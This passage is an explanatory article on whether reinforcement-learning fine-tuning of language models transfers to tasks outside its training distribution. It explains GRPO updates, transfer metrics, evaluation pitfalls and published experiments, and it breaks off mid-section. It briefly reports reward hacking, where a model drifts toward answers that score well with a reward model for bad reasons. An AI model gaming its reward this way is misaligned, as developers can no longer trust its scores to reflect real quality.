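# Does reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models transfer beyond its training distribution?

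## How language models are trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning, or RL fine-tuning, is a stage in training large language models. The model produces answers or actions, a scoring procedure grades them, and small changes to the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it mostly to mathematics and programming, and increasingly to simulated office work, because a program can often grade the results. A model that improves at its training tasks may or may not improve at others. Researchers call the training's effect on other tasks transfer, and how much of it occurs is an open question.

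### From raw text to scored work

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large collection of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing, but it has no settled habit of answering questions and may respond to one by writing more questions.

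In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or a stronger model write example answers, and training makes the model being tuned more likely to produce them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It gives the SFT objective as minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid q)$, where $q$ is a question, $c$ is the example answer with its working, and $\pi_\theta(c \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $c$ in response to $q$. The example sets in the survey range from 817 questions to 1.4 million samples, and most concentrate on mathematics and code.

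Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is useful when a good example answer is hard to write but the better of two drafts is fairly easy to pick. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI researchers used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3. They collected human comparisons between model outputs and used them to train a second network, the reward model, which can score new answers without a person present. These scores served as the reward signal for fine-tuning. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the model in training can drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons, which is one form of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking, and DeepSeek used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage.

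Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek had the model write its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming problems, software ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, was given for putting the reasoning between designated tags, and neither reward measured the quality of that reasoning.

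DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without SFT. The resulting model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and its average single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Its writing and its answers to open-domain questions remained weak, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the RL stage's narrow focus on reasoning tasks. The lack of SFT, which normally teaches a model to write for a reader, could also explain the weakness, and this case can't separate the two causes. For its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the laboratory added SFT on reasoning and non-reasoning examples and a second round of RL on a wider mix of prompts.

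The training described so far involves a single answer to a single prompt. An agent acts over many steps through tools or an interface and sees the result of each action before it takes the next. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, training an agent requires an environment and tasks. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as a file system or a simulated application. A task adds a prompt and a grader. In one of their examples, the model edits a code repository with a failing test, and the grader then runs the tests. In another, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates on a copy of Airbnb. In a third, it must build a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel.

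Real pipelines mix these stages more than the list suggests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one RL stage that combines reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences, partly because training on them one after another tends to make the model lose earlier skills. For the reasoning and agent tasks, the main reward depends on the outcome, so a long run of actions may receive a single score at the end.

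### One step of GRPO

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the general theory, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action according to its policy, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's aim is to maximise the total reward. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the actions are the tokens it writes.

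Training also needs a rule for turning rewards into changes of probability. The common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, and compares each answer's reward with that estimate. GRPO does without the extra network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO compares each answer's reward only with the rewards of the other answers the model gave to the same prompt.

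A step starts with one question. The model answers it $G$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the answers differ. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. GRPO then computes the advantage $A_i$ of each answer from the group's average reward $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

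Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

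The update weights every token in an answer by that answer's advantage. It shifts the parameters so that the tokens of the two right answers become more probable at the points where they occurred, and the tokens of the six wrong answers become less probable. Clipping and a penalty keep the shift small. Clipping removes the gain from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its old value, and the penalty increases as the model diverges from a reference copy. After one step, the model should be slightly more likely to answer this problem correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers.

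The rule gives every token in an answer the same score, so a correct answer that contains a pointless detour, or two errors that cancel out, gets +1.73 even on the tokens in the detour or the errors. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores each reasoning step separately. That version did better in the paper's tests, but it needs a model that can grade the steps. When only the final answer is checked, training favors good steps over bad ones only because, over many samples, good steps appear more often in correct answers.

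The split between right and wrong also determines how much the model learns from a question. The same formula gives these values for a group of eight:

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
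| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no update | – |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a contrast between the right and the wrong answers. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when half the answers are right, and it is zero when all are right or all are wrong. Such unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in about two groups out of three (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66). Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups provide no signal on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

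So the tasks have to suit the model's current ability. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of attempts, or one in 64 or 128, before training starts. RL of this kind amplifies what the model already does occasionally, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails until training on other tasks has improved it enough to succeed once.

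The method varies between laboratories. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. This doesn't change the direction of the update for any one question, but it changes how much each question counts relative to the others.

The model learns from answers it has just produced, which researchers call on-policy learning, and this matters for later arguments about transfer. *DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of a simpler method that trains only on correct answers. One uses answers from the starting model, and the other uses answers from the current model. The two performed about equally well early on, but the on-policy version did clearly better later, when the current model had moved away from the starting one. Large training runs are only approximately on-policy. To save time,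 *DeepSeek-V3.2* generates a big batch of answers and makes several updates from it, so the later updates use answers from a slightly older version of the model. It drops below-average answers from the calculation when the current model has moved too far from the version that generated them.

### Somebody has to choose the tasks

Pretraining can use nearly all the text a developer can collect, so a model can learn some tax law or some Portuguese without anyone deciding that it should. RL needs tasks, graders and often simulated environments, and somebody has to make or select each of them. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) calls pretraining data "naturally abundant" and data for agents "inherently scarce". Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* lists the time needed to design and collect data among the obstacles to scaling up post-training.

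Developers have responded by creating synthetic tasks. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that plants bugs in existing software and writes a matching problem description for each, which yielded about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports 51,566 candidate tasks, before final selection, from 100 synthetic environments. These counts are a poor measure of variety, since all of the roughly 800,000 planted-bug tasks involve repairing software. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a wider range of training, with over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. Besides writing and general question answering, it reports training specialist models in six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The list does not name office work such as bookkeeping, which would fall under "general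 agent tasks" if it is covered at all.

Chetan Rane, who heads agent and RL environment products at the data company Scale AI, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some laboratories now concentrate on coding, others on business customers, and others perhaps on consumers.

An update from a mathematics problem changes parameters that the model also uses to draft a letter or fill in a spreadsheet, so it can improve or worsen performance on those tasks too. The GRPO formula does not determine which. People close to the work give different accounts. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, states that large-scale RL on coding agents also improved results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Rane told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are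 "fundamental limitations". One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over to other abilities less well than other tasks do. All of these sources have an interest in the answer. Xiaomi has a model to promote, and companies that sell training tasks would sell fewer of them if a few subjects were enough.

### How large a part RL now plays

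The current wave of RL training began in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek described its method but did not release its training data, and within months many other groups were reproducing the model with open data, as Zhang and colleagues document. RL on agent tasks spread over the rest of 2025 and into 2026, first in software and then in office work. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) describes RL on more than 100,000 code tasks, as well as on terminal operations, web development and general tool use.

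RL is no longer a minor part of training, but public figures on its share are few, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on RL scaling "thin". *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a budget for post-training, the stages after pretraining, of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the company scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more computation than pretraining had. For the later Composer 2.5, which starts from another company's open model, Cursor states that 85% of the computation went into additional training and RL. All of these figures combine RL with other further training, and Cursor's shares are probably high for the industry because it builds specialist coding models.

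A growing share of training effort therefore goes into a stage whose contents developers choose. They need to know whether they must train for each kind of work separately. If RL on software repair also makes a model better at auditing accounts or planning a clinic's rota, then training on a few easily graded subjects will improve models at most office jobs without much further work on each. If it does not, every occupation needs its own environments, tasks and graders, and automation will come sooner to work whose results are easy to check than to work where even experts disagree about what a good result is.

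## What counts as transfer and how it is measured

Transfer is the effect of training on a model's performance on tasks outside the training distribution, and it can be positive, zero or negative. The training distribution is the range of tasks, formats and interfaces that the training examples come from. To establish transfer, a researcher has to know what the training contained and compare the trained model with the same model without that training. If the researcher is wrong about what the training contained, or the comparison is flawed, a higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) may have little to do with transfer.

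### Six distances from the training tasks

Suppose a laboratory trains a model by RL on problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a number as its answer. Test tasks can differ from this training in small or large ways:

| Distance | Example of a test task | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | A problem from next year's paper in the same competition | Only the problem itself |
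| Harder problems | An olympiad problem that takes many more steps | The length and difficulty of the working |
| Another subject | A multiple-choice question on contract law | The knowledge and the style of argument |
| Another environment or interface | Finding and correcting a wrong total in a spreadsheet program | The actions, and the need to react to their results |
| Tasks with no automatic check | Instructions that teach a beginner to mend a puncture | The standard of success |
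| A whole job | A month as bookkeeper to a small firm | Deciding what to do, dealing with people, living with earlier mistakes |

New problems from the same competition as the training problems are still in the training distribution. A gain on them means that the model did more than memorise its training answers, but it is weak evidence of wider transfer. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that RL on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same test performance as RL on the test questions. The two sets are apparently so similar that a good score on one is little guide to how the model would do on different kinds of questions.

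Tasks that can't be checked automatically need a judge. *How2Everything* (2026), for example, collects how-to procedures from the web and uses a language model to score new ones, since no simple rule can determine whether instructions would work.

The table's order is only approximate. A test can change several things at once, and an easy law question may be closer to what a model can already do than an olympiad problem. The distances also depend on the training, so the competition paper is the distant task for a model trained on spreadsheets.

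Suppose the model gains 12 points on next year's paper, 4 on olympiad problems and none on contract law. RL has then generalized to harder problems but not to another subject, so two research groups could publish opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing different tests. Published conclusions differ in roughly this way, though the models differ too. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that gains carried over between mathematics and programming but not to fields such as law, whereas *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) reports broad gains from training on mathematics alone.

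### Points, odds and the Transferability Index

The simplest measure is the gain in percentage points. To combine several benchmarks, Hu and colleagues weight each by the number of answers it contributes:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t (A_t - B_t)}{\sum_t N_t R_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of problems in benchmark $t$, $R_t$ is the number of times the model attempts the full benchmark, and $B_t$ and $A_t$ are its accuracy before and after training. The measure is easy to read, but large benchmarks dominate it, and it counts equal gains in accuracy the same even though they remove a larger share of errors when accuracy starts higher. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half.

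The odds ratio takes account of the level. The odds of a right answer are $A/(1-A)$, so an accuracy of 50% gives odds of 1 and an accuracy of 60% gives odds of 1.5. The odds ratio for that improvement is 1.5. From 90% to 95% the odds go from 9 to 19, a ratio of 2.1. The version that pools several benchmarks is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t\, A_t (1 - B_t)}{\sum_t N_t R_t\, B_t (1 - A_t)}$$

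and a value above 1 indicates improvement.

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. For each benchmark, the test subtracts the number of correct answers expected if both models were equally good from the trained model's actual number. It then adds these differences across all benchmarks, squares the sum and divides by the variance expected from chance alone. If training made no difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

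A model might answer 50 of 100 benchmark questions correctly before training and 60 after. If the two versions were equally good, the expected score would be 55 for each, so the trained model scored 5 above expectation. The test statistic is the square of that difference divided by its variance, 25/12.4 = 2.0, which could easily arise by chance. With 500 questions and the same percentages, the statistic is 10.1, which would rarely arise by chance.

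Hu and colleagues ran two small mathematics benchmarks 16 times each. Their gain and odds ratio weight each benchmark by its number of answers, so the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME count as much as 480 problems attempted once. Repeating a benchmark averages out the luck in a model's sampling, but not the luck in which questions the benchmark contains. A significance test therefore must not treat repeated answers to the same question as independent. In the example, that mistake would count five runs through the same 100 questions as 500 independent answers and raise the result from 2.0 to 10.1.

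Neither points nor odds relate the gain elsewhere to the gain in the training subject. The Transferability Index, which Huan and colleagues introduced, does. For each benchmark it uses the relative gain, $(A-B)/B$:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain outside mathematics}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100\%$$

If scores in mathematics rise from 40% to 60% (a relative gain of 50%) and scores elsewhere rise from 50% to 60% (a relative gain of 20%), the index is 20/50, or 40%. Huan and colleagues calculate it separately for other reasoning tasks, such as coding and science questions, and for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions about format.

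Because the index is a ratio, it behaves badly when the gain in mathematics is small. These three invented models improve by the same amount outside mathematics:

| Score in mathematics | Score elsewhere | Transferability Index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 75% | 50% → 55% | 20% |
| 50% → 51% | 50% → 55% | 500% |
| 50% → 49% | 50% → 55% | −500% |

A difference of two points in mathematics, which could be noise, moves the index from strongly positive to strongly negative.

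A benchmark with a very low starting score can also distort the index. Suppose a model falls from 50% to 45% on three benchmarks outside mathematics, a relative loss of 10% on each, and rises from 2% to 10% on a fourth, a relative gain of 400%. The average relative gain across the four is 92.5%. If the relative gain in mathematics is 50%, the index is 185%, even though the model's average accuracy outside mathematics fell by 1.75 points.

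Something similar happened in Huan and colleagues' published scores. One of their SFT models has an index of +741.5% for other reasoning tasks. Its relative gain in mathematics was only about 18%, and its score on ACPBench, a set of planning problems, rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without ACPBench, the index would be about −25%. Anyone who quotes the index should therefore also report the scores on each benchmark before and after training.

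### Gains that are not transfer

Even a carefully calculated gain on unfamiliar tasks may come from learning the answer format rather than from giving better answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The starting model ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RL on mathematics, which had trained it to box its answers, the model put the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a scoring program that looks only for a box marks the first one wrong. Over 500 questions, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points from RL. On the same outputs, a program that accepts a stated answer in either form measured a gain of 9.8 points, and another public program, which also accepts an option written out on its own line, measured 1.0.

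Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters and three multiple-choice benchmarks, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. The figure was 77% when language models, instead of the scoring program, read a sample of the responses. These gains were measured with public scoring programs on Lyu's own test outputs, and nobody has yet split the published gains in this way. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the starting model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a format effect on free-form mathematics. After RL on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy on the harder MATH-500 rose by 13 points under strict scoring but by only 3 under lenient scoring.

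Format does not explain every gain. *How2Everything* applied the same RL recipe to checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining. The gain from RL grew from 3.6 points at 10% of pretraining to 20.3 at the end. A format should be about as easy for an early checkpoint to learn as for a late one, so the late checkpoints must have learned something else as well.

Gains from longer answers are harder to classify as transfer. RL on reasoning tasks tends to make models write out more of their reasoning, which can help with a law question as well as with algebra. Users who accept the extra time and cost do get better answers, but part of the improvement might also be available from the starting model if it were asked to reason at length and given enough room to do so. If the limit on output length cuts off one model's answers more often than the other's, the comparison measures the effect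 of that limit.

Extra attempts can mislead in the same way. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticise papers that allow the RL model more attempts than the baseline. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has a 94% chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts, so comparing pass@8 with pass@1 could show a large gain without any training. Scores can also depend on how often a model answers. On one set of factual questions, an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 unanswered, while an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost equal, at 17.4% and 17.1%. If a benchmark counts unanswered questions as errors, the RL-trained model gains from guessing.

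Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can also inflate results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a common starting model for RL research, reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which contains newer problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion was zero. Qwen had therefore probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems during training. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern with a similar test, but they warn that it does not catch every overlap.

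Contamination can inflate the gain from RL if RL makes memorised answers easier to retrieve, but it does not always do so, because the model had also seen the questions before RL. Wu and colleagues found signs of such inflation in Qwen, whose MATH-500 score rose even when the rewards were random. They then generated arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, which could not have been in the pretraining data. On these expressions, only correct rewards gave steady improvement, and the trained model did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. So RL can produce real gains in this model, but old mathematics benchmarks are a poor measure of their size.

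When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can mistake the effect of training on a subject for transfer to it. If the data includes a few thousand questions about contracts, a better score in law is not transfer from mathematics. They cannot rule this out for DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek did not release its training data. Hu and colleagues therefore limited their survey of existing models to those with published RL data. They started with 31 models that they had confirmed to be RL-trained and kept 12 that met this condition and two further conditions, on model size and type of starting model. They then added larger versions of some of the 12.

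### The choice of baseline

The size of a gain also depends on the baseline model. Some researchers use the raw pretrained model, so the gain includes everything learned after pretraining, from answering questions at all to reasoning better. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) argues that such a model only continues text plausibly. In one example, the model gave a wrong answer and then explained, like a textbook, why that answer was wrong. Scoring the first letter as the model's considered answer therefore misinterprets the output.

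Careless testing lowers this baseline further. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on RL and compared the scores they reported for the model before training with official or standardized ones. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples. But adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, so a model said to reason better after training should still outperform a starting model that is given them.

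Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained every model on the test format before comparing them, an approach called train-before-test. Each model first went through RL on a single example with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, where it was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Under ordinary testing, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After this training, the lead almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's answers, kept an advantage.

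The preparation is itself RL on mathematics, so it may have taught the raw model some of what the other models already knew. Wang and Heckel found that the improvement carried over to questions left out of the preparation, which makes memorisation of particular questions unlikely, but this check cannot separate familiarity with a kind of task from skill at it. Still, the result shows that a small amount of training brought the raw model close to the fine-tuned ones, which is a good reason not to treat a 27-point gap as new ability.

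An instruction-tuned model is a better baseline than a purely pretrained one for measuring what a further stage of RL adds in practice, because it already answers questions in a usable form. Hu and colleagues excluded purely pretrained models for this reason. But an instruction-tuned model often has a long and partly unknown training history, which may include RL on the subjects the researcher wants to hold out. A small gain may then mean that an earlier stage had already produced most of the benefit.

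Neither baseline separates the effect of RL from the effect of more training on the same material. Separating them requires comparing the RL model with an SFT model that had the same starting point, questions and amount of computation. Huan and colleagues made a similar comparison by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same questions. One copy imitated full solutions by a larger model, and the other went through RL with only the correct answers as a guide. Using the same questions does not equalise the computation, because RL generates many attempts at each question. The SFT copy also learned from a stronger model's reasoning, which the RL copy did not receive. A difference between the copies could therefore come from the training method or from the teacher's style.

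### What a clean test would need

A clean test uses training data that others can inspect and a starting model whose own training is documented as fully as possible. Researchers remove any training data that overlaps with the test questions and include some tests written after the starting model's release. They also hold out whole subjects or environments from training, because a random split of one collection only yields new problems of the same kind. Before seeing the results, they should decide how far from the training data they want to test.

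For scoring, Lyu recommends naming the program that extracts the answers, reporting how often it finds an answer in the starting model's output, and rescoring the stored outputs with a second program that accepts more formats. Tu and colleagues add that the starting and fine-tuned models should have the same number of attempts, and that papers should report unanswered questions separately.

The experiment should use starting models from more than one family, as Wu and colleagues advise, because researchers can otherwise mistake a peculiarity of Qwen's pretraining for a property of RL. They should also repeat the experiment, because chance alone could account for some of the growing number of inconsistent results that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) set out to explain. According to Tu and colleagues, the random seed and the sampling settings can move a score on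 the 2024 or 2025 AIME by 3 to 5 points. Each test has 30 questions, so one more right answer is worth 3.3 points. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds. Testing one trained model three times measures only the noise in the test, so researchers have to repeat the training to find out whether it would have the same effect again.

Hu and colleagues' training experiment meets several of these conditions. They trained three copies of one small model with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single field (mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive questions), after removing overlap with the tests. They then tested every copy on 16 benchmarks across the three fields, and repeated the mathematics training with a model from another family. But the main result for each field comes from a single trained model, and all three copies started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1,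 whose earlier training data are not public.

Cost is the obvious reason for such gaps. Training three starting models on three subjects, with both RL and SFT and three repetitions of each, would take 54 runs. Academic groups can afford that only with small models, and the 32-billion-parameter pair in Lyu's tests suggests that an effect found in small models may disappear in larger ones.

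## From mathematics and code to other subjects

Because of the cost, most experiments on transfer between subjects use small open models, and much of the evidence comes from two papers. Hu and colleagues find little transfer to dissimilar subjects, whereas Huan and colleagues report broad gains from training on mathematics alone. Both papers publish their scores for each benchmark, and these scores differ much less than the papers' conclusions.

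### Eighteen models before and after RL

Hu and colleagues compared 18 open models that developers had fine-tuned with RL to the models they started from. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fourteen were trained on mathematics, programming or both, two on finance, one on chat and one on following instructions. Of the 16 benchmarks, four cover mathematics and seven cover programming. The other five require knowledge of a field or careful reading: LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance), MedQA and PubMedQA (medicine), and TabFact, in which the model judges whether a statement about a table is true. After RL, accuracy was on average 2.87 percentage points higher in a model's training subjects and 3.19 points lower in the others.

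Neither average describes a typical model. Eight of the 18 lost accuracy even in their own training subject. Two models from the Absolute Zero series gained 30 and 25 points in programming, and without them the average in-domain change is −0.2 points. The model that gained 30 points solved 0.5% of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, before training and 76.8% after. It was built for programming and surely knew more Python than 0.5% suggests, so before training it probably didn't present its code in the form the test program expected.

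Some of the losses look just as artificial. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a set of true-or-false questions. Blind guessing would get about half of them right, so the scoring program must have failed to recognise most of the answers. Hu and colleagues' limit of 16,192 tokens per answer may also have lowered some scores, because a model that RL has taught to reason at greater length reaches that limit more often. That could be why DeepCoder-14B, which was trained on programming, fell from 34.5% to 23.8% on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad.

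The average also gives large benchmarks too much weight, because it counts every answer equally. Calculated from the published scores, LegalBench's share of the answers on the five knowledge benchmarks is over 60%, and FinBench's is about a quarter. Hu and colleagues use the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model as an example of failed transfer, reporting that it lost 23.3 points outside programming (another table in the same paper gives 38.8). Yet the model improved on six of the nine non-programming benchmarks, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. Most of the pooled loss comes from LegalBench, where its score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. If each of the nine benchmarks counts equally, the model gains 14 points on average.

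With equal weights, the average out-of-domain change across all 18 models is about +0.5 points instead of −3.2. Eleven models still lose accuracy outside their subject, and the median change is about −2 points. The typical model therefore gets slightly worse, but the average change depends heavily on the weighting.

Hu and colleagues report that models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, and lost 0.3 on the knowledge benchmarks. Models trained only on programming gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics, but that average covers just three models, and most of it is due to the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model's strange starting score on GSM8K.

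Comparisons of published models also reflect anything else the developers did between the two versions. The paper lists Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as trained on instruction following, but the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. RL on instruction following could hardly have produced that gain alone, so the developer probably trained the model on mathematics as well.

### One subject at a time

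Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment removes these differences in history, because its three single-subject copies share a starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each copy made one pass through its 40,000 problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 11 of the 16 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before RL | After mathematics | After programming | After knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
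| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
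| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

Training on mathematics raised scores on six of the seven programming benchmarks, by up to 4 points. Training on programming raised scores slightly on two mathematics benchmarks and lowered them on the other two. Its results were uneven even in programming, where the BigCodeBench score more than doubled but the HumanEval score fell by 12 points.

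On LegalBench, all three copies scored within half a point of the starting model. Scores on the two medical benchmarks moved in opposite directions, and finance scores fell after every kind of training. Hu and colleagues report an overall out-of-domain loss of 1.81 points for the mathematics copy, and FinBench alone accounts for about that much. With equal weights, this copy gained about half a point outside mathematics.

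The knowledge copy's result is the most puzzling. Its average reward rose by 71% during training, so it clearly learned to answer its training questions. But it lost 10.6 points on FinBench and 4 on MedQA, and its overall decline on the knowledge benchmarks is statistically significant. "Knowledge-intensive reasoning" may be too broad a category for training on one part of it to help with another.

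A change of three points on one benchmark is probably weak evidence. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues extended the mathematics training to two passes and tested the model along the way. After one pass it scored 30.8% on MedQA and 72.6% on MATH-500, whereas the main mathematics copy, also after one pass, had scored 23.3% and 87.1%. It is unclear whether the training or the testing produced this discrepancy, but the 7.5-point gap on MedQA is larger than any effect of mathematics training on medicine in the table.

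A finer series of checkpoints, taken every 100 steps, shows a smoother trend. The gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, and the loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 to 1.5. Longer training widened the gap, mostly because mathematics scores kept rising.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the mathematics training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. That model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, both statistically significant. They take this as support for their conclusion, because the difference between the two gains is about 5 points, as it was for the first model. But Llama improved outside mathematics while the first model got worse, and that difference matters to someone who wants to know whether mathematics training helps with medicine. On MedQA, Llama went from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine.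 It presumably knew many of the answers already, and training helped it either to work them out or to state them in a form the scoring program could read.

### Does similar reasoning explain the pattern?

Hu and colleagues attribute transfer between subjects to a shared pattern of reasoning. Mathematics and programming proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal or financial question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence.

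To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and had GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as, for instance, planning, setting up the problem, carrying out a step or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of subjects with the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

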